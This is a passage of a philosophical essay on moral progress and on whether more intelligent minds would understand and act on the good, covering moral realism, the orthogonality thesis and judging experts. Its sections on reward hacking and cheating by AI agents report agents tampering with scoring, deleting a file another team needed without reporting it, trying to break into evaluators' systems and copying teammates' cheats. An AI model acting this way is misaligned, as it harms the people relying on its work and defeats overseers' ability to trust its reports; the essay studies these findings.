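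Huemer argues that anti-realists cannot explain why the moral views of so many cultures have changed in the same direction. Natural selection is too slow, since explicit racism was socially acceptable in the United States until the 1960s and did not become unacceptable because racists started having fewer children. Culture can change faster, but that does not explain why so many cultures changed in the same way. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes discredited torture and won women the vote at about the same time.

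Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers. Some people are less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes, though usually not those whose correction would depart furthest from accepted opinion. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought promises and oaths could not bind them. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further. Huemer expects reformers to have an advantage because they tend to reason better than their opponents and hold more influential positions. He applies this explanation to the end of slavery.

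1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

On Huemer's account, the injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable without physically causing anything. If he is right, more intelligent reformers might find moral errors faster. But influential people can also spread moral errors. In the early twentieth century, many professors and writers who saw themselves as reformers campaigned for eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit.

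In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that values seem to have shifted globally towards liberalism but argues that anti-realism explains this better. Huemer's case is strongest against explanations that give each reform a separate cause, and weaker against the explanation that a single social change could have encouraged several reforms at once.

### An unseen catastrophe

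The same history can be alarming. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every society has had grave moral blind spots, and many wrongdoers sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. His parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he doubts it is so special.

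His second argument is about probability. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as our treatment of prisoners or of the world's poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. So it is more likely than not that at least one of the practices is catastrophically wrong.

The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If no two could occur together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 15 times 5 per cent, or 75 per cent. If they tended to occur together, it would be lower than in the independent case. Williams points out that some exclude each other, since a society cannot punish the same criminals too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks 15 is too few and 5 per cent often too low. For example, Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year.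 If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is as bad as killing a million people.

Williams writes for moral realists, and someone who denies that whole societies can be mistaken about morality will not share his worry. For readers who accept that societies can be mistaken, he makes a good case that there is plenty left to correct. Those mistakes may go uncorrected, so he wants societies to treat intellectual progress as urgent and to save resources for changing course.

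### Measuring the past by present values

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that to show morality has improved, we need a standard of improvement and evidence that the changes met it. Our present values are the easiest standard to use, but using them almost guarantees a favourable result. Similarly, someone who walks aimlessly will seem to have made progress if she treats the place where she ends up as her destination.

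Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the "Better Futures" series, raises the problem that modern values shaped the people who now judge history. It is therefore not surprising that they prefer modern values to older ones. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian, and people would probably have seen those values as progress too.

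Whether a change counts as moral progress can depend on the standard used to judge it. Total utilitarians think that, other things being equal, a world with more happy people is better. They might regard the shift to small families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman. They might also count the growth of prisons and factory farms as moral decline. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in them.

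Huemer writes that it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Factory farming does not directly refute him, because people may have come to disapprove more of cruelty while treating animals worse. But it shows that people do not always act more kindly when their beliefs become kinder.

We can partly avoid the problem by judging a change by the values people held before it. A judge who sentenced people to burn as witches believed that they had harmed their neighbours by magic. If he had learned that nobody can do this, he would have had to admit, by his own standards, that he had killed innocent people. Enslaved people also did not need modern values to know that slavery was bad for them. These cases are solid evidence of improvement, but much of that improvement is in factual knowledge and in listening to people whom others had ignored. They do not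 establish that present values are closer to the truth on every question.

### Change without insight

Power can change moral beliefs without giving anyone a better reason for them. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. Britain pushed many other countries into giving up the slave trade. Egalitarian values may have spread partly because egalitarian societies do better in an industrial economy. If so, Forethought warns, the trend may not survive in a world where human labour has no economic value. Values can also spread by selection, when the people who hold them save more or have more children.

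These explanations do not always rule out moral insight. Britain put pressure on other countries after a long moral campaign at home, and the campaigners may have been right even if the countries that gave in were only being prudent.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain both moral progress and its reversal. They concentrate on inclusiveness, the widening of moral concern beyond one's own group. They think humans evolved a capacity for both inclusion and exclusion, and that conditions determine which prevails. For our distant ancestors, trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one only meant a lost opportunity, so evolution favoured suspicion. Inclusive morality is therefore a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved.

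Those gains can disappear if the conditions return, or if enough people merely believe they have. Nazi Germany instructed its schoolteachers, in a manual, to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Before the Rwandan genocide, propagandists called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell see such language as evidence of earlier progress, because propagandists would not need to describe people as vermin unless most of their audience already thought that human beings deserve moral consideration.

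If they are right, safety could be the common cause of many liberal reforms. Huemer considers a similar idea and replies that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. His objection is reasonable, but many aristocrats feared plague, war and each other, so they may have been less secure than he suggests.

Their theory makes it harder to infer from human moral progress that posthumans would progress too. If safety did more than intelligence to widen human concern, a brilliant posthuman that felt threatened might care about very few others. But a machine that did not evolve among hostile tribes and infectious strangers might lack the human tendency to exclude outsiders.

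### Old principles and new goods

Most of the progress in these arguments comes from applying old principles to more beings. Slave owners already valued their own freedom, and abolitionists argued that enslaved people had an equal claim to it. Campaigners against cruelty to animals relied on the already accepted idea that pain is bad. These reforms mostly concern the right rather than the good. The most ambitious claims about posthumans require a different kind of progress, the discovery that something nobody had valued before is worth having for its own sake.

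A few historical changes might count as discoveries of new goods. Some seventeenth-century English writers compared mountains to warts on the face of the Earth, but by the nineteenth century tourists were crossing Europe to admire the Alps. The literary historian Marjorie Hope Nicolson traced the change in *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory* (1959). The discovery was partly local, since Chinese painters had loved mountains for centuries. Beauty was also already a familiar good. Similarly, people in 1500 knew what it was to love music, though nobody had heard a symphony.

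Forethought imagines explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. This would take a lot of explaining, though the priest presumably knew what it was like to have a secret. A better example of a newer moral idea is the value of choosing one's own way of life. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own way of arranging his life is best partly because it is his own. Many earlier societies would have found that a strange reason to approve of a life. Still, Mill was building on people's much older dislike of being told what to do.

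None of these is clearly a wholly new kind of good, partly because almost any discovery can count as a new form of beauty or pleasure if we describe it broadly enough. The same would be true of many posthuman discoveries. If posthumans found something that was to music what a symphony is to a lullaby, humans might miss most of what was good about it but still have some idea why anyone would want it.

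New goods have often depended on new means. Composers could not write for an orchestra until there were orchestras, and fewer people would have crossed the Alps for pleasure without decent roads and inns. Posthumans might likewise have access to more goods because they have new means, without being wiser about value. A few thousand years is a short time to look for new kinds of good, so the lack of a clear case of such a discovery is only weak evidence that none remain.

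### Convergence, a plateau or a fork

If moral understanding kept improving, minds that began with different values might come to agree. A Forethought essay concludes that, under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would both reach an accurate view of the good and want to act on it.

Present moral agreement is weak evidence that moral understanding keeps improving over long periods, because people agree most about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that getting what you want is what matters can both support a malaria vaccine. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any desires left, and the second might see little point in such a life. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off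 from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

This comparison assumes that nothing guides the walkers to the same place. If both could see the same church spire and wanted to reach it, a longer walk would bring them together. Realists think ethics has something like that spire, so the comparison alone will not persuade them.

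Past progress may also have relied on methods that will not work for the problems that remain. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and organising. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Designers might create digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, even if the servitude is bad.

Forethought thinks that people are more likely to converge on the same moral views if moral realism is true, but that convergence is still far from guaranteed. The correct view would probably strike most people as very weird. They might avoid learning it if believing that something is right is enough to motivate people to do it. Otherwise, they might learn it and carry on as before. If anti-realism is true, people have less reason to converge. To converge, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences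 are best, out of a vast range that includes many nobody has had, and shared human preferences are too vague to settle this.

Superintelligent advisers could correct many factual and logical errors, and Forethought expects AI to eventually reason about ethics better than any human. But people may choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians tend to do with human advisers. Others will not want to follow the advice. For example, a man may suspect that after years of reflection he would no longer put his wife's interests first, but still choose to put them first now.

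Forethought finds both very little agreement and agreement among humans, aliens and AIs more plausible than the common view that humans would eventually agree with each other but not with the other two. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to one precise view, such as decisive arguments or experiences that reveal their own value, might well work on other minds too. If so, humans could come to share a posthuman's better understanding. If there is very little agreement, each kind of mind might only come to understand its own values better. Forethought recommends acting as if broad agreement is possible, partly because good actions would achieve more if it is, but this reason for acting is not evidence that broad agreement is possible.

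Improvement could also level off. Some of the reforms Huemer describes, such as abolishing slavery, can be completed. Huemer expects further progress, but if reformers one day found nothing more to correct, it would be hard for people living then to tell whether there was nothing important left to learn or whether mistakes remained that nobody alive could see.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill advises people to assume they have "almost no idea" what the best achievable futures would look like. He wants society to aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which it could guide itself to a near-best future, rather than for one of those futures directly. In a viatopia, the risk of extinction would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection.

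People already disagree about where such a society should go. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures keep recognisably human values. To people who hold it, a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if it contained a lot of moral reflection. Others, including Faggella, think great futures must have values, and perhaps inhabitants, radically different from today's. Moorhouse thinks the two sides might be able to compromise. If they developed separately instead, the descendants of each could see their own history as a long period of moral progress leading to themselves.

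## Whether greater intelligence brings moral understanding and good conduct

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett think people often tacitly assume that a more intelligent machine will also be more moral. This assumption combines two claims: that intelligence brings moral understanding, and that whoever understands morality will act on it. Either could be true without the other. The conclusion that posthumans may understand the good far better than humans do depends only on the first. But anyone who would hand power to them also has to expect them to behave well.

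The political philosopher John Rawls allowed for this difference when he described the sense of justice that citizens need. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, this sense of justice includes being able to understand and apply principles of justice, and normally wanting to act from them. Other people can find out whether a shopkeeper knows what honesty requires by asking her about difficult cases, but it is harder to find out why she gives the right change. She may care about treating customers fairly, or she may just be afraid of the police.

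### From intelligence to moral understanding

Some moral mistakes result from factual ones, as when judges sentenced people to burn as witches. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed newborns could hardly feel pain. A mind better at weighing evidence might have corrected that belief decades earlier.

Better memory and more careful reasoning could also expose inconsistency and bias. A manager may believe that she promotes people on merit, but if she could recall and compare all her promotion decisions, she might notice that she favours people from her old university.

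In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals, but he does not deny that intelligence may help with moral thinking. His summary of the paper cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria, unlike much of the German population. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish and did not need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

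Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that people's abilities to respond to moral considerations and to evidence depend on each other as they develop, and cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, machines that became very intelligent would probably acquire moral abilities too, and removing those abilities would damage their intelligence. But children learn about facts and about other people's feelings in the same few years, often from the same people. Machines may learn about them quite differently, so it is hard to know how far the human evidence applies.

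A 2025 essay, *The Superwisdom Thesis*, goes much further and argues that reasoning and evaluation are a single ability, that of recognising patterns. On this view, a mind that can tell an elegant equation from a clumsy one uses the same ability it needs to tell good conduct from bad. A machine that repeatedly improves itself must also be able to recognise what would be better than its present design. The essay concludes that such a machine could not become superintelligent without also becoming wise, and that it would protect humans because it would recognise their value.

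The essay's main evidence is that very different systems arrive at the same solutions. Bees and optimisation software both produce hexagonal patterns, because hexagons divide a surface into equal cells with the least total length of wall. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar streamlined bodies. The essay argues from these cases that some arrangements are objectively better than others and that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover which ones.

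Hexagons are better only for certain purposes. They let a bee store honey using less wax, and they would also let someone build a prison camp using less fence. A superintelligence would know the geometry, but it could not work out from the geometry alone whether it should build the camp.

The essay also proposes a more general test: things are valuable if they create or sustain complex systems whose parts work well together. Turning all life on Earth into computer hardware would fail this test. But malaria parasites are complex systems whose parts work very well together, and hardly anyone thinks it is good that there are so many of them. Finally, the essay does not call an extremely powerful machine with arbitrary goals superintelligent. This makes the thesis true almost by definition, but it does not make such a machine any less dangerous.

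### Where better reasoning may not help

Two doctors may agree on every fact about a dying patient and still disagree about whether another month of life would be worth the pain. Neither has made a mistake in logic, and no medical test would settle their disagreement. If moral realism is true, one of them may be wrong, but it is not obvious what new evidence a more intelligent mind would have. Having gone through similar pain might help, but a patient of average intelligence could have had that experience when neither doctor has.

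Intelligence can also help people justify what they already want to do. As a young man, Benjamin Franklin gave up eating animals and came to regard catching fish as a kind of murder. Then, on a voyage from Boston, he smelled cod frying. He remembered seeing smaller fish inside the stomachs of larger ones, decided that if fish ate each other he might eat them, and ate the cod. He wrote in his autobiography, "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature", since it lets one find a reason for anything one wants to do.

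Some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, produce similar justifications. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how often agents engage in reward hacking, which means using a trick to get credit for a task instead of doing it properly. In 72 per cent of the reward hacking cases found, the agent's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the trick. This suggests that models often treat such tricks as legitimate ways to solve the problem. A more capable model might avoid more of these errors, or it might write rationales whose flaws were harder to detect.

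### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Bostrom gave the best-known statement of the view that intelligence does not guarantee good conduct. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. "Almost" allows for odd exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

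The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who fear superintelligence also have in mind a broader general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for moral reasons. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that far surpassed humans in general intelligence could not do the same.

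Dung replies that a superintelligence might answer moral questions very well and still not care about the answers.

1. Something can motivate a mind only if it serves goals that the mind already has.
2. A superintelligence might have making paperclips as its only final goal.
3. In nearly all circumstances, giving up that goal would lead to fewer paperclips.
4. So in nearly all circumstances, the superintelligence would have no motive to give it up, even if it knew that the goal was morally bad.

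Dung compares this to a player wanting his football team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the opposing team, and his present team would be less likely to win. Changing his goal would therefore be a bad idea, judged by the goal he has now.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) makes a similar argument. If the paperclip machine asks whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It would therefore adopt the new goal only if it expected that to lead to more paperclips. This could happen if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine adopted the goal, and promised to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

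The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal must have been more like "make paperclips until you find something worthier to do". He later acknowledged that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that minds can have fixed final goals of this kind, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

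The claim most open to dispute is that only existing goals can motivate a mind. Philosophers who follow David Hume tend to accept it. Others think that recognising a reason can itself create a new desire. Human experience seems to support them, since people sometimes give up long-held ambitions because they come to think them worthless. Dung suggests in reply that the final goals of humans may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also replies that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI even if they are not in humans.

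He supports this by pointing to how developers train many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for some outcomes and learns to act in ways that increase it. Developers can choose almost any reward, including a pointless one, and the system will become skilled at getting it. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting rewards instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards would work, very capable systems might have a narrower range of goals.

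Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it does not make bad goals likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people too easily conclude that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals because it could have them. A lottery machine can produce almost any combination of numbers, but an AI's goals depend on what its developers do, and they do not choose at random. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider several ways intelligence might lead to kindness. A machine might find it useful to cooperate with humans, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think these are insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for them, so the outcome depends largely on the designers.

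### Whether moral judgement motivates

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges something to be good or right has some motivation to pursue it. Externalists deny this. They think a man could sincerely judge that he ought to visit his mother and still feel no inclination to go.

If internalism is true, perhaps a superintelligence that knew what was right would have to be moved by it. Häggström sets out three conditions for a superintelligence to know what is right and act on it. Moral realism would have to be true, so that there was something to know. Any sufficiently intelligent mind would have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel such a mind to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He calls the second condition "moral cognitivism", though most philosophers use that term for the view that moral judgements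 are beliefs.

| Are there independent moral truths? | Can any sufficiently intelligent mind learn them? | Does knowing them compel it to act? | What a superintelligence would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Follow whatever goals it has |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Perhaps act badly out of ignorance |
| Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps know what is right and ignore it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Act on the moral truth |

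The last condition goes beyond ordinary internalism. Someone can feel some motivation to visit his mother but still stay home to watch football. A superintelligence might likewise feel a slight reluctance to kill people but a much stronger desire for paperclips. Many internalists also think that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

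Philosophers also disagree about moral realism and internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

Dung argues that even strong internalism, the view that genuine moral judgement brings motivation, would not protect anyone. He imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this is possible and say that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgement, just as she may say that a professor of ethics who feels no pull towards behaving well is only using moral words as other people use them. If she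 is right, intelligence alone may not bring genuine moral judgement, though the machine could still predict which actions thoughtful people would condemn and explain their reasons in detail.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, also considers what would have to be true for smarter AIs to be safe because they were more moral. AIs that knew about morality would have to base their decisions on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors have elsewhere compared an AI that fails to do this to a sociopath, who may know the moral rules and ignore them. The comparison gives a good reason not to rely on teaching an AI about human values, though most people who know the rules follow them much of the time.

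Hendrycks adds that the true morality would have to be good for humans. A powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure. Bostrom considered a version in which a superintelligence turns all the matter it can reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which it would leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals and convert the rest. Humans could therefore have reason to fear a superintelligence even if it understood the good perfectly and acted on it.

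Other possibilities lie between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating a mind's changing goals as a path that may eventually reach a stable goal. That could be almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only the one that morality prescribes if the Tall Order holds. There might instead be a few hundred stable goals, some good and some terrible, and the one a mind reached would depend on the goals it started with.

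### How humans treat pigs

The comparison with animals can also give us reason to doubt that superior minds would treat us well. Humans understand far more than pigs do about almost everything, including what is good for pigs. They know that pigs are social and curious, and have taught a few to move a cursor with a joystick. But they kill about 1.5 billion pigs a year. Many slaughterhouses stun pigs with carbon dioxide, which makes them gasp and try to escape.

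People have not always treated pigs better as they learned more about them. In 1379, a court in Burgundy tried a herd of pigs for trampling a child to death, executed three of them and pardoned the rest. Hardly anyone today thinks a pig can be guilty of a crime. Yet a modern pig may spend its whole life indoors on a concrete floor, which would have been unusual in the Middle Ages. Farmers needed to know a lot about breeding, nutrition and disease to keep pigs this way.

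One reply is that factory farming shows a failure of moral understanding, because people know many facts about pigs but do not fully grasp that the pigs' suffering matters, or avoid thinking about it. A better mind might correct this mistake, as some humans have. Millions of people have stopped eating meat out of concern for animals, while wolves, as far as anyone knows, never spare their prey out of pity.

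The reply may be right about many people, but they probably lack more than understanding. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of professors in the United States. About 60 per cent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. The survey relied on self-reports, and some of the ethicists who ate meat presumably saw nothing wrong with it. Still, the two groups differed much more in their moral views than in what they ate.

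A posthuman would not necessarily share the human motives for farming animals. It might have no use for meat, and it could have enough resources to treat humans well without giving up much. But it might want the land and energy that humans use, and the history of pig farming suggests that even a mind that knew exactly what humans needed might not provide it.

### Cheating by AI agents

Current AI agents provide some direct evidence about capability and conduct. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file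 that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Uncertainty of this size is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst results.

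All these agents can do useful work, so capability alone does not stop an agent from cheating. Some newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The newer model may cheat less because it is more capable or because its developer changed how it was trained, and the figures do not separate the two explanations.

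*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked for cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. More capable models did not attempt it consistently more or less often, and AISI concludes that training has a substantial effect. In one test, which a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. A less capable model might have been just as inclined to pursue the answer but unable to try this.

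Conduct also depends on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, although seeing this presumably did not change their intelligence. When they saw the teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

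None of these rates measures moral understanding. An agent that rarely cheats may have learned to avoid certain actions without grasping what is wrong with them, and an agent that often cheats may know that it is breaking the rules. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes agents that ignored instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning. AISI likewise found models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked models about their attempts afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

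## Why a lesser judge has trouble recognising a better moral understanding

Even if a posthuman understood the good far better than any human does and wished humans well, people would still have to tell it apart from a clever fraud or a mind that was sincere but badly wrong. Plato and John Stuart Mill both proposed deciding which of two goods is better by asking someone who had tried both.

### Judges who have tried both

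In Book IX of the *Republic*, Socrates compares a lover of money, a lover of honour and a lover of wisdom, each of whom says that his life is the most pleasant. Socrates thinks we should believe the lover of wisdom, who has known the pleasures of gain since childhood. He has enjoyed honour too, because people honour anyone who succeeds at what he sets out to do. The other two have never experienced the pleasure of understanding how things are.

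Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) for deciding which of two pleasures is more desirable. The competent judges are people who have experienced both, and the more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them clearly prefer, provided they don't prefer it because they feel morally obliged to. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. If the fool disagrees, he wrote, that is because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

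The test works well enough for choosing between city and country life, since plenty of people have lived in both. It is much less useful for comparing human goods with posthuman ones. Humans have not experienced posthuman goods, so by Mill's rule they are in the fool's position and cannot judge. But the posthumans may not be competent judges either, since a machine that was never human might never have been hungry or fallen in love.

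An enhanced human would have done these things once, but might no longer be able to enjoy them. A man of fifty may remember that at seven he could happily spend an afternoon damming a stream. If he tries it again he will probably be bored within half an hour, and it is hard to say whether his memory makes him a good judge of what such an afternoon was worth.

Mill faced a similar problem, because some people enjoy poetry and ideas in their youth and later sink into idleness. He answered that they had lost the capacity for nobler feelings, which he called "a very tender plant", rather than chosen the lower pleasure over the higher. This is plausible, but it applies equally to posthumans. A posthuman who finds friendship dull may have outgrown it or lost the capacity for it, and might not know which.

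Plato describes someone who rises from the bottom of the world to the middle and, never having seen the top, looks down and thinks he has reached it. Humans could be making the same mistake about their moral understanding, and so could a posthuman that compared itself with humans.

### Being glad afterwards

Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, examines a further problem with asking people who have changed. He is writing about radical enhancement, which means raising human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is possible now. Blackford is sure that it would alter the standards by which people later judged whether they had been right to do it. He credits Agar with the observation that someone might enhance herself for bad reasons, and make the wrong choice by the values she had at the time, yet be glad of it afterwards. (Paul's vampires raise the same doubt.)

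The same thing can happen to a whole country. A government may adopt a policy whose effects its citizens would have dreaded, and the policy may change them so much that they welcome those effects. Blackford notes that our ancestors might have prevented many changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of sexual taboos, if they had seen them coming. But most of the people who now approve of those changes grew up after they happened.

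When people approve of how they have changed, their approval is stronger evidence that the change was good if they would have complained about a bad one. Many adults who take up the violin give up, and some wish they had never started, so it is some evidence in the violin's favour when others say it was worth the effort. But if a drug made people love whatever they did next, everyone who took it would be delighted, even if they spent the following week counting gravel. Nobody knows whether radically enhanced people would be more like the violinists or the drug takers.

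Blackford gives some weight to the testimony of people who have changed. People become parents, doctors and soldiers knowing that their values will shift, and their present values usually include some openness to this. They can also watch others who have gone before them. Blackford calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown" because it would transform people and no one has yet observed such a transformation. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to something she can roughly picture, whereas a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure. Blackford sees radical enhancement as a risky adventure.

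He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and taking stock along the way. This would help with Mill's test, because at each stage some people would clearly remember the previous one. However, even if each group of judges approved the next step, the last group might end up with values that would have horrified the first. The two groups would disagree about whether the change was progress or corruption, and no one would have known both sets of values well.

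### Telling a doctor from a pretender

When people cannot judge a matter themselves, they usually look for an expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. He would have to question them about health and disease, but judging their answers takes medical knowledge, so it seems that only a doctor can recognise a doctor.

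Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should do when two supposed experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third-party assessments of their expertise (including degrees and licences), signs of bias or self-interest, and track records.

A novice has trouble using arguments to judge between experts because the arguments depend largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth she cannot check. She may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a practised debater can sound quick and smooth without knowing more. The warning applies especially to posthumans, who could presumably out-debate any human from either side.

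Agreement is weak evidence when the people who agree have not judged independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. A digital mind able to copy itself could produce as many supporters as it liked. Licences help only if someone qualified issues them, and no human board could write an exam that distinguished good posthuman moralists from bad ones. Bias could affect both sides, since a posthuman that advised humans to give it more power would have an obvious interest in their agreeing, and humans have an interest in refusing.

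That leaves track records, the most promising kind of evidence in most fields. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* explains that they work because, in some fields, people who know nothing about the subject can see whether an expert has succeeded. Anyone can check whether it rained when a forecaster said it would. A car's owner may not understand the mechanic's explanation but can see whether the car starts. Medicine is harder to judge, because some patients recover without treatment and others die in spite of it, but a good drug's benefit becomes clear over thousands of patients. Hardly anyone can check a result in particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and their reactors work, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the physicists.

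Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if outsiders have no such test for it and it has no links to a field that they can test. His most likely examples are morality and art. Suppose a posthuman advises a family to give half its income to strangers, and the family does so. The strangers become healthier and the family stops going on holiday, as everyone expected. These results don't settle the original disagreement, which was about whether the strangers' better health was worth the family's lost holidays.

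In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi named this difficulty the credentials problem. As Nguyen presents the argument, a moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice. Only someone with moral expertise can see that the advice is correct and that the reasons for it are good, so people who need a moral expert cannot identify one.

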